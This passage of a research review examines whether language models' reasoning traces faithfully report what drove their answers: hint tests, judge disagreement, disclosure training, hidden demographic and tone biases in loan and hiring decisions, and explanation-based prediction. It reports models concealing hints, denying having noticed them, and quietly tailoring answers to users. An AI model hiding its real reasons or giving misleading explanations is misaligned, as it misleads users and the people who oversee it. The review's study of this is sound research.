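A model that leaves a hint out of its trace may still report it when asked. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with hints that always pointed to wrong answers. When the prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced their reasoning. They said they had noticed one in 99.4% of trials. Mehta concludes that models see the hints and deliberately leave them out.

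The results don't support a conclusion that strong. The 20.7% covers all trials, including those in which the hint had no effect. In one printed example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answers that GDP stands for gross domestic product, although a tag in the prompt marks a different option as verified. The response doesn't mention the tag, but the tag didn't determine the answer, so a faithful explanation could omit it. Across the main experiment, the models chose the hinted option in only 22% of trials. The 20.7% therefore isn't comparable with Anthropic's or Young's rates, which cover only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.

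The follow-up question behind the 99.4% figure suggests that there was a hint, and the model can look back at the original question to find it, so a yes doesn't show that the model noticed the hint while writing its answer. The reported rates also conflict with the paper's table of outcomes. The rates allow for only about 33 denials, but the table lists 317 trials in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it and then denied noticing it.

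Mehta also told the models to check each question for hints and report any they found. In the main experiment, every response to a question with a hint then mentioned it, but 68.2% of responses to questions without hints were also scored as mentioning one. Mehta treats these as false reports. Some may be scoring errors, because the scoring searched for words such as "hint" and "metadata" and would probably have counted "I see no hints here" as a report of a hint.

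The instruction seems to have affected the answers as well. In a separate experiment, accuracy was 43.6% without the instruction and 27.7% with it, while the share of answers that followed the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. The conditions did not use matched questions, so differences in difficulty may have contributed. But if the effect is real, asking a model to disclose its use of a hint can change how often it follows the hint.

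### What counts as acknowledging a hint

The score also depends on who or what reads the traces. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three scorers to the same 10,276 influenced cases. One searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of traces. Another used the same patterns but passed the unmatched traces to a panel of three language models, which raised the rate to 82.6%. The third was the Claude Sonnet 4 judge, which had to decide whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, and its rate was 69.7%. (The paper's breakdown by hint type implies about 82% for the patterns alone, so the 74.4% is less certain than the other two.)

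The overall rates hide much larger disagreements about particular hints:

| What the hint cited | Influenced cases | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer expected by an automatic grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
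| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the patterns and panel found an acknowledgement in 883 traces where Claude Sonnet 4 found none, and the reverse happened only twice. Agreement was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.06). The choice of scorer also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the patterns and panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo 3.1 rises from ninth to third.

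Young illustrates the disagreement with a trace that mentions the professor's suggestion of B, followed by the claim that a careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The pattern search counts this as an acknowledgement because the trace mentions the professor, but the judge doesn't because the trace presents the chemistry as the reason. Young considers both readings defensible and has no human labels to decide between them.

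The stricter reading seems better for explaining an answer. The sample includes this case only because the model chose a different answer without the hint, so the chemistry alone probably didn't lead to B. An explanation based on this trace would attribute the answer to the chemistry. The looser reading is more useful to someone who only wants to know whether the prompt contained a professor's opinion. But a strict judge can still be too lenient. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a trace that called D "most consistent with the expected format" as an acknowledgement of the metadata, although the phrase is vague.

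### When leaving out a hint is unfaithful

A low score can mean that traces misrepresent how models reach their answers, or only that they leave something out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a trace is not in itself an explanation. They give three conditions that a faithful trace must meet:

- Its steps must be sound by the standards of good reasoning.
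- Its steps must be causally relevant. If someone can replace a statement with its opposite and get the same answer, the statement was irrelevant.
- It must be complete, in the sense that it discloses the relevant causes of the answer.

Hint tests mostly concern completeness. Barez and colleagues want a trace to give enough insight into the reasoning for the task at hand, though it need not match the model's internal computation one to one. In one of their examples, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer is 4, and it wrote a derivation that used invented arithmetic to reach 4. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning treated it as a way to interpret models. They recommend that researchers keep using traces for communication but verify them by other means before treating them as explanations.

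Their soundness condition fits poorly with the usual meaning of faithfulness. A trace that gives a bad reason, such as "I chose B because the professor did", might fail the condition even if it accurately reports what happened. The argument about hints doesn't need this condition, however, because omitting a hint makes a trace incomplete whether or not the rest of its reasoning is sound.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts traces as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. A trace compresses a computation spread across a large network into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, three sets of reasoning questions and three kinds of hint. In every combination, the hint test classed at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. They then applied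 other measures to the traces that had failed.

One test replaced the whole trace with an ellipsis, as Cox and colleagues did, to see whether the answer changed. By this measure, more than 20% of the failed traces passed in many settings, and up to 60% did for the smallest Llama model. Another was the test that removes the knowledge behind one step from the model's weights. For the same model, at least half of the traces the researchers could test this way had a step that mattered. This standard is lenient because one influential step is enough for the whole trace to pass.

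Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question, reasoning that if one trace omitted the hint only for lack of room, another should mention it. Their measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of k traces mentions the hint, counting only runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer. With the professor hint and 16 traces, faithful@k reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares, faithful@k hardly rose as k increased.

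The 0.9 sounds more reassuring than it is. If each trace independently mentions the hint with probability q, then

faithful@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.13 and k = 16, this gives 0.89. A model could therefore get close to Gemma's score while leaving the hint out of 87% of its traces, and a user normally sees only one. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the measure doesn't just pick out lucky runs, because luck would make the curves rise similarly for all hints, whereas the metadata and black-square curves stay nearly flat. But a very low q also gives a nearly flat curve. At q = 0.005, the score after 16 traces is only 0.08. The difference between hints is real, but it doesn't show that the omissions come from a lack of space.

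Their most informative test measures how the hint reaches the answer. It uses the direct and indirect effects that *Making Reasoning Matter* borrowed from causal mediation analysis. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Starting from the original prompt and the trace written for it, the researchers change one of the two at a time:

- Direct effect: the change in p from adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the original trace.
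- Indirect effect: the change in p from swapping in the trace written under the hint while keeping the original prompt.

Suppose p is 0.10 at baseline, 0.40 when only the hint is added, and 0.50 when only the trace is swapped. The direct effect is then 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.40, which means that much of the hint's influence passes through the trace. For the three small models, the professor hint had a positive indirect effect on every set of questions, even when the trace didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for metadata hints, and generally smaller for black-square hints. This pattern mostly held for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the traces written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

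These results are good evidence that a trace can affect the answer without mentioning the hint. They are weaker evidence that the traces explain the answers. If a hint leads a model to write an argument for C, and the argument then makes it answer C, the indirect effect will be large even though the trace omits the reason for the argument. The explanation in the mortgage example had the same flaw when the note about the branch manager changed a digit in the trace.

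Zaman and Srivastava's scorer was also weak. It agreed with their manual labels on 80% of cases, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If these figures come from the same sample, about 16% of the traces really mentioned the hint, and a scorer that labeled every trace "no mention" would have matched the manual labels 84% of the time. The researchers repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

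The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful, and both papers recommend checking traces with causal tests. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't make everything else in a trace false. But the hint test selects cases where the hint apparently changed the answer. If the model would have chosen A without the hint, a reader who wants to know why it chose C needs to know about the hint. For that reader, the omission is serious whether the trace is called incomplete or unfaithful.

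### Training a model to disclose hints

If disclosure depends mainly on what models have learned to write, training should be able to improve it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) have a model answer two-option questions that contain a hint. A second language model sees the question, the trace and the answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the hint. If the prediction is right, the trace counts as faithful and is rewarded. The trace therefore has to reveal the hint's influence when there was one, and must not claim an influence when there was none.

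When a trace fails, the model rewrites it to state the hint's influence openly, making up to ten attempts to write a version that leads the predictor to the right answer. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely. With gpt-oss-120b, this method reached a given score about five times faster than reinforcement learning without rewriting. It also scored higher on hints the model had not seen in training, at 81% compared with about 67%.

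Training doesn't discourage the model from following hints. In one example, a user asks whether it was unacceptable to eat the last donut after their husband had said he was saving it, and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, the model answers no, and its trace describes the act as minor. After training, the model still answers no, but its trace contains an argument that the act was inconsiderate and the answer should be yes, followed by a plan to adjust the response to the user's view. This lets a reader see that the user's opinion decided the answer.

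Plain accuracy would be a poor measure of success, because hints change only a minority of answers. If a hint changed 20% of answers, a predictor that always said "no influence" would be right 80% of the time. Hase and Potts therefore use the G-mean. It combines recall, the share of influenced answers that the predictor identifies, with the false positive rate (FPR), the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags:

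G-mean = √(recall × (1 − FPR))

A predictor that never reports an influence has a recall of 0, and so a G-mean of 0. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised recall from 12% to 87% with an FPR below 3%. If the FPR was 3% both before and after training, the G-mean rose from √(0.12 × 0.97) = 0.34 to √(0.87 × 0.97) = 0.92, a gain of 58 points. The gains in the paper for its four main datasets range from 31 to 48 points, so the recall figures may come from a different run or way of averaging. The paper's headline figure for training on hints is 35 points.

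The low false positive rate matters as much as the gain, because a model that had only learned to add "I was influenced by the hint" to every trace would have high recall but would also flag most of the uninfluenced answers. Training also beat prompting for Qwen3-235B. The trained model's G-mean was 25 points higher than the best prompt achieved, even though that prompt described the test itself.

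### From hints to other influences

Hase and Potts also trained the model on related questions that did not involve hints. A language model wrote variations on each question, for example by asking for the least instead of the most or by replacing a mixture of minerals with a mixture of gases. Hase and Potts kept the variations on which the predictor and the model would have given different answers, so that the predictor needed the trace. The gain was only about 2 points of accuracy.

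Accuracy and G-mean are different scales, so this comparison exaggerates the gap. If a hint changed 20% of answers, raising recall from 12% to 87% would add 15 points of accuracy (0.20 × 75), which is still far more than 2. Some of the 2 points came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, which made them easier to predict without the trace. On SNLI and a set of questions about justice, the trace's contribution rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. On two other datasets, the improvement came from the answers alone, and MMLU showed no improvement.

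The difference is probably due to how much the trace has to convey. A trace needs one extra sentence to reveal a hint's influence, and the rewriter knows which one. A trace that helps a predictor with a reworded question has to convey how the model thinks about the subject. Rewriting succeeded almost every time for hints but only 70% to 80% of the time for related questions, even with ten attempts. Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two tasks and found no transfer between them. Learning to disclose hints does not seem to make traces more informative in general, though other researchers have since trained models on explanations of real conversations.

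Most hints in these tests persuade by recommending an option, but Hase and Potts also tried four that dissuade, such as a fake code comment that marks an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% with persuading hints but only from 53% to 57% with dissuading ones, although the two kinds changed a similar share of answers (22% and 18%). The researchers suspect that language models handle negation poorly. The friend's remark that the opening of a cover letter is weak resembles a dissuading hint, so even the disclosure of hints may not carry over to that example.

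Information outside the user's message can also influence a model's answer to a real request. An assistant might find the friend's opinion in an email while looking for the letter. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. Their questions are closer to ordinary requests than multiple-choice questions are. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the prompt contains signs of the user's political views. The model answers in free text, and an LLM judge decides whether the answer takes the user's side. In another pass, without seeing the answer, the judge decides whether the trace states an intention to tailor the response to the user.

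The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search. When the answer sided with the user, a stated intention to tailor it appeared less often in every model's traces if the information came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1. Such statements were also less common when the model had to infer the user's view from raw emails or notes than when a summary gave the view directly. Scoring with a different judge produced higher rates for every model but the same differences.

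Gema and colleagues also report how often an answer took the user's side without a trace that stated the intention, as a share of all the cases they analysed. If F is the share of answers that took the user's side and V is the share of those whose traces stated the intention, this is

F × (1 − V)

By this measure, the difference between tools and user messages was smaller, at 3 to 21 points, but appeared in all 15 models. OLMo's traces rarely included a stated intention to tailor the answer to information from a tool, but its answers seldom matched the user's view in those cases, so there was less tailoring to disclose.

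The evidence that the preferences caused the answers is weaker than in a multiple-choice test, which keeps only the cases where the answer switched. Gema and colleagues keep cases where the model took no firm position without the information. This helps, but a model that took a side for other reasons would still sometimes match the user's side by chance. Each scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that ignored them and always chose the same side would match half the time. Averaged over the models, the observed match rates ranged from 43% for raw material from a tool to 58% for a summary in the user's message. Some traces may therefore omit the preference because it had less influence, in which case part of the difference would reflect accurate reporting.

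Telling the models to attribute relevant information to its source didn't reliably help. The instruction narrowed the difference between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the difference narrowed mostly because the models got worse at disclosing what the user's message contained. Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, try to detect tailored answers. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73 when it read both the trace and the reply. Adding the trace to the reply raised the AUC by at most 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool.

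## Unmentioned influences on hiring, loan and admission decisions

Hint tests cover only the influences an experimenter thought to plant. A real loan application contains dozens of details that might sway a model, such as a name, a hobby or a spelling mistake, and nobody knows in advance which ones do. Researchers have looked for such influences in ordinary text by asking models the same question in two directions and by rewriting documents one detail at a time.

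### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions with opposite correct answers, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" In one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered no in 198 of 200 runs. In the trace printed in the paper, it reasoned correctly that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. The same argument implies that the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model still answered no in 126 of 200 runs, this time reasoning that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense.

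Each trace is coherent by itself. A reader who saw only the second would get an explanation about continents, although the model doesn't apply that standard when the question runs the other way. The contradiction shows up only in the pair, so the researchers scored pairs. They put 4,834 of them to 15 models, ten times per question, on subjects such as the release dates of films and the lengths of books. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

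- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned toward yes or toward no by at least 5 points across all questions of that kind.
- Its mistakes went in the direction of that lean.

The rates of unfaithful pairs for models from 2024 and early 2025 ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.37% (about 18 pairs). Claude's rate was so low partly because it often declined to commit to an answer. With a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, it gave at least one undecided response to 27% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the number of unfaithful pairs rose slightly because the model sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no.

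Some of the pairs counted as unfaithful may contain faithful traces. The order of the names in a question might affect which release date the model recalls, and the trace would then accurately state the model's mistaken reason. In the typical model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts cited. In another 18%, the model cited the same facts but switched its argument, which faulty recall can't explain. The researchers could also partly predict the model's lean toward yes or no from its internal states before the trace began, much as Cox and colleagues did on other yes/no tasks.

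### Searching for influences in ordinary documents

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) compare a model's decisions on two versions of the same document, because a loan application can't be reversed to produce a question with a known opposite answer. They call a factor an unverbalised bias if it systematically shifts a model's decisions but the model doesn't give it as a reason in its trace. "Bias" here covers any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

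The search is automatic:

1. A language model reads 30 of the documents, without seeing any decisions, and proposes factors that might sway a decision.
2. Another model rewrites each document twice, once to add or emphasise the factor and once to remove or reverse it.
3. The model under test writes a trace and a decision for both versions, and a program counts the pairs in which the decision changed.
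4. An LLM judge reads the traces from those pairs and checks whether the model gave the factor as a reason.

A factor counts as an unverbalised bias if it changes more decisions in one direction than in the other, by more than chance would explain, and the model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs in which the decision changed.

The researchers check the first condition with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the two versions got different decisions. If the factor makes no difference, the decisions should change in each direction about equally often. The test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With dozens of factors per model, some would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the researchers divide the 5% by the number of factors.

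The 30% threshold is lenient, but its exact value matters little because models cited most factors either very often or hardly ever. Only about 8% of the factors that changed decisions were cited at rates between 20% and 40%.

### One sentence about religion

One test gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In the published example, the model rejected one version because it considered the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem. It approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither trace cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs in which the decision changed.

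An illustrative split, which is not from the paper, shows where such a figure could come from. Suppose the model approved 222 applications only in the minority-religion version and 130 only in the majority-religion version. The difference is

(222 − 130) / 2,500 = 3.7%

If religion made no difference, the 352 changes would have split into about 176 each way. The probability of a split as uneven as 222 to 130 would then be about one in a million, close to the value the paper reports for the real counts.

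The 12.4% is hard to interpret because the model decided on each version only once, with some randomness in its output, so some borderline decisions would have changed even between identical applications. If all 130 changes against the trend were random, about 130 of the 222 changes with it probably were too, which leaves 92 that religion accounts for. The model cited religion in about 44 of the 352 cases. If all 44 were among those 92, it disclosed religion in nearly half of the cases where it mattered, but if they were spread evenly across the 352, it did so in about one in eight. Running each version many times would help distinguish these possibilities.

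### Results for seven models

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The loan and admission files were synthetic. The table shows which factors shifted decisions without being cited, and in how many models.

| Task | Documents | Factors tested | Unverbalised biases (number of models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 90 | Gender (5), race (5), Spanish fluency (1) |
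| Loans | 2,500 | 152 | Gender (5), English proficiency (3), formal tone (2), race or ethnicity (2), religion (1) |
| Admissions | 1,500 | 79 | Race (4), gender (3) |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority group. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 points and averaged 3.4. The paper counts 52 of them, but many come from different rewrites of the same factor, such as swapping pronouns in one test and first names in another.

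The gender and race effects in hiring were already known. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), the source of the résumés, found gaps of up to 12% in interview rates when the prompt contained realistic details such as a company's name and culture, with no sign of the bias in the models' traces. The automatic search also found factors that a demographic audit would probably miss. QwQ-32B was 4 percentage points more likely to interview candidates for an IT job at Meta if their résumés mentioned fluent Spanish, although the job didn't require it. Gemma 3 27B approved formally worded loan applications 4.4 percentage points more often than casual ones, and it cited tone in only 2.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

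A follow-up tested four other models on 200 résumés with different languages. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German changed it by −2.5 to +2 points. This suggests that Spanish acts partly as a sign of ethnicity, but none of these effects passed the full test.

The same factor can go unmentioned in one task and be discussed in another. English proficiency had an unverbalised effect of 2 to 5 points on loan decisions. In a hiring test, it moved decisions by 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79% of responses, so it did not count as unverbalised.

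### Most candidate factors did appear in the traces

A list of omissions gives a one-sided picture of what traces contain. The search covered 2,247 combinations of factor and model. Adding up the paper's filtering tables shows that the program dropped 1,836 of these, or 82%, because the model cited the factor too often. The share was 68% for hiring, 85% for loans and 91% for admissions. Only 52 combinations, about 2%, were classed as unverbalised biases, and the rest had no reliable effect. Models often cited the factors with the largest effects. In one test, moving a candidate's address to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points, and the model cited location every time.

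The 82% doesn't measure faithfulness, though. The program dropped more than half of those 1,836 combinations before any rewriting, because the models already cited the factor on the original documents. Nobody tested whether the factor affected the models' decisions in those cases. A model may cite a credit score that had no effect on its decision.

Grok 4.1 Fast discussed race in 67.5% of its admissions traces in one test, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and sometimes described an applicant's background as adding diversity. On loans, it noted demographic details but called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The judge counted such dismissals as mentions too. If a dismissed detail did affect the decision, the trace would contain a false denial, which is worse for a reader than not mentioning the detail, but the method would still classify the factor as verbalised.

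The judge agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 samples. In most of the disagreements, it marked a mention where the annotators found none, so the search probably missed some unverbalised biases.

Reasoning models disclosed more than standard models in earlier hint tests, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues found no such difference in loan decisions. They compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a standard model built on the same base, and found three unverbalised biases in each. The paper reports that the models' traces cited almost the same share of the significant factors, 97.0% and 97.2%. However, the 99 factors it calls significant for QwQ-32B include every factor tested, and its filtering table lists 25 of them as not significant. That leaves only the bias counts to compare, and three per model is too few to show whether training on long reasoning helps.

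### When the stated reason is real but incomplete

In another pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it, and its reasoning treated the income as implausible for a janitor and a sign of possible fraud. When the application described him as African American, the model approved the loan, and its reasoning described the income as strong. An explanation based on the first trace would cite the mismatch between job and income. That mismatch is real and may well have led to the rejection, but the reader wouldn't learn that it raised no concern in the other version.

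In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of this kind of influence passes through the content of the trace. They gave Qwen3-8B eight résumés under names that suggested candidates of different races and genders, and collected 500 traces for each version. They grouped the sentences by meaning and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each kind. For example, remarks that a candidate's earlier job was more senior lowered the chance. Sentences that helped a candidate tended to be somewhat more common for Black women than for white men (a correlation of 0.25), in line with the bias in the decisions.

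On average, the kinds of sentences that appeared in the trace accounted for 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the name influences many small choices about what to mention, and the model then reasons from what it has written. As with hints, an explanation based on the trace could give reasons that contributed to the decision but leave out why the model raised them.

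The 77.5% figure is uncertain because it comes from a regression rather than from editing the traces, and the effect was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. If the sentences counted include ones that only state the decision, those would also inflate the figure, because they predict the decision almost perfectly without causing it.

A model's stated reasons can also change when its decisions barely do. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues built 8,373 pairs from real US mortgage applications in *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026). Both versions in a pair had the same applicant finances, but one gave data for a neighbourhood with a large minority population and the other for a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income. Four small open models gave a decision and, for denials, chose from nine standard reasons, without writing a reasoning trace first.

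Mistral 7B denied the two versions at nearly the same rate, but when it denied both, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of 15 comparisons. A search that counts only changed decisions would find almost nothing here, even though the neighbourhood influences the explanation an applicant receives. The other three models denied the minority-neighbourhood versions more often, by up to 20.6 points. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction.

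### What else a rewrite changes

These results depend on whether the rewrite changes only one thing. In the published example of formal tone, the casual applicant wants to "just relax and have some great times" on holiday, while the formal applicant has been "diligently managing" their finances and needs a holiday with the family. The formal text therefore also describes a more careful person with a more sympathetic purpose. The model's trace includes criticism of the casual applicant's financial priorities, which may be a fair description of how the model read the text.

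An LLM judge removed 235 of 556 candidate factors because their rewrites also changed too many other things. For instance, lengthening a résumé also added achievements. A factor passed if at least 75% of its sampled pairs were acceptable, so some flawed pairs remained.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, added names, pronouns and gender-coded descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic" to 2,484 résumés, asked five models to estimate a salary, and measured the effects of different changes separately. The estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions than for the female versions. Where names, honorifics and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. A trace that attributed the higher estimate to the candidate's decisiveness would therefore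 be partly right.

The results also show that the direction of a bias depends on the output. Models in the interview experiment favoured women, while those in the salary experiment favoured men.

The 2025 results also may not hold for current models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage cases, changing only the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the gap in yes/no decisions was −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. However, they ran the models mostly with reasoning switched off and used only 12 basic profiles for each task. They also didn't test tone, language or religion, which may still influence decisions.

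### From an omission to an explanation

An average shift of a few points changes only a small share of decisions, though that can still be many at a large lender. Religion probably made no difference for most of the 2,500 loan applicants, so an explanation that left it out would be missing nothing. Finding out whether it mattered for one rejected applicant would require running both versions of that application repeatedly and comparing the approval rates.

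Even then, the test would show only that one factor was missing. A complete explanation of the rejection would have to include the other influences, their relative weight and how they combined. The search also covers only factors that the proposing model suggests. In a validation test, it found 34 of 40 biases that the researchers had secretly instructed a model to apply, but all of these came from factors the search had already proposed.

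The decisions in these experiments are also yes or no. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues suggest that for open-ended tasks, the same paired rewriting could be used with another measurement, such as a quality score or the number of times a reply mentions something. For the cover letter, counting how often the model advises cutting the opening would miss some effects of the friend's remark. The remark might only make the reply blunter or move that advice from the end of the reply to the beginning.

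## Predicting a model's decisions from its explanations

An explanation that leaves out an influence such as religion or tone may still let a reader predict most of the model's other decisions. A search for unmentioned influences can find the omission, but it doesn't measure how much a reader learns from the rest of the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations help with predicting other decisions. They showed a predictor one of a model's decisions, with or without the model's explanation, and asked how the same model would decide a similar case.

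The researchers also wanted a test that would keep working as models improve. A hint test works only when a model changes its answer because of the hint, and a test with reversed questions works only when a model contradicts itself. Better models do both less often, which leaves fewer cases to score. The researchers call this the vanishing signal problem. In a blog post about the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 showed signs of reliably ignoring the usual hints, and that Anthropic retired its hint measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic wrote in that model's system card that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

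The criticism applies best to crude hints and to outright contradictions, which were already rare in some models of early 2025. But the open-weight models Young tested still followed hints thousands of times in 2026, and researchers can search for unverbalised biases without relying on crude hints or outright contradictions.

### Measuring the gain in prediction

Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, incomes in 1994, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Templates turned each record into a short description, such as one of a married woman aged 18 to 30 in an entry-level research job with a low salary and no overtime. The model had to answer a question with two possible answers, such as whether she would leave her job soon, and explain its choice.

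The researchers paired each question with a counterfactual, another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. They preferred existing records because edited ones can be impossible. When they tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties whose menopause had come at 40 or later. But not all of their own records describe real people, because the employee data are synthetic and a program generated the moral dilemmas.

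The study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each dataset. Five language models served as predictors: gpt-oss-20b and four of the tested models (Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash). Each one predicted the tested model's answer to the counterfactual twice, first after seeing the original question, the tested model's answer and the counterfactual, and then with the explanation added. The tested models wrote some explanations before the answer and others after it (post hoc), so the results mix the two kinds.

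If Acc is the share of correct predictions, the two measures are:

- Simulatability gain = Acc(with explanation) − Acc(without explanation)
- Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) = simulatability gain / (1 − Acc(without explanation))

Suppose predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. They gain 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 9 / 30 = 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30% of the errors. If the starting accuracy were 85%, the same gain would give an NSG of 9 / 15 = 0.60. A negative NSG means that predictors did worse with the explanations.

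### What the explanations added

For all 18 models, explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, for an NSG of 11% to 37%. The table shows ten of the models, with all figures in percent. The last column is the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All predictors wrong |
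|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
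| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest NSG (36.5%) even though it was right on only about 53% of the questions with a known answer. An inaccurate model can score high because NSG measures how well an explanation fits the model, regardless of whether the model is right about heart disease.

An NSG of 100% was impossible because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. The researchers ran two models repeatedly to find the NSG of a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. This maximum was 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, so the NSG from the explanations was less than half of the maximum.

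NSG also varied widely by subject. It was 43% on the diabetes questions and 6% on the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, NSG on the dilemmas was −30%.

Much of the benefit seems to come from showing predictors that a difference doesn't matter. Without an explanation, they often predicted that the model would change its answer when it didn't. Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 20% with the explanation. If the answer stayed the same in two thirds of all pairs, this improvement alone would add about 12 points of accuracy, roughly its whole gain. Explanations that show which details a model ignores are useful, but an explanation could also have this effect just by making the original answer look well supported. In that case, another model's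 defence of the same answer might work nearly as well.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

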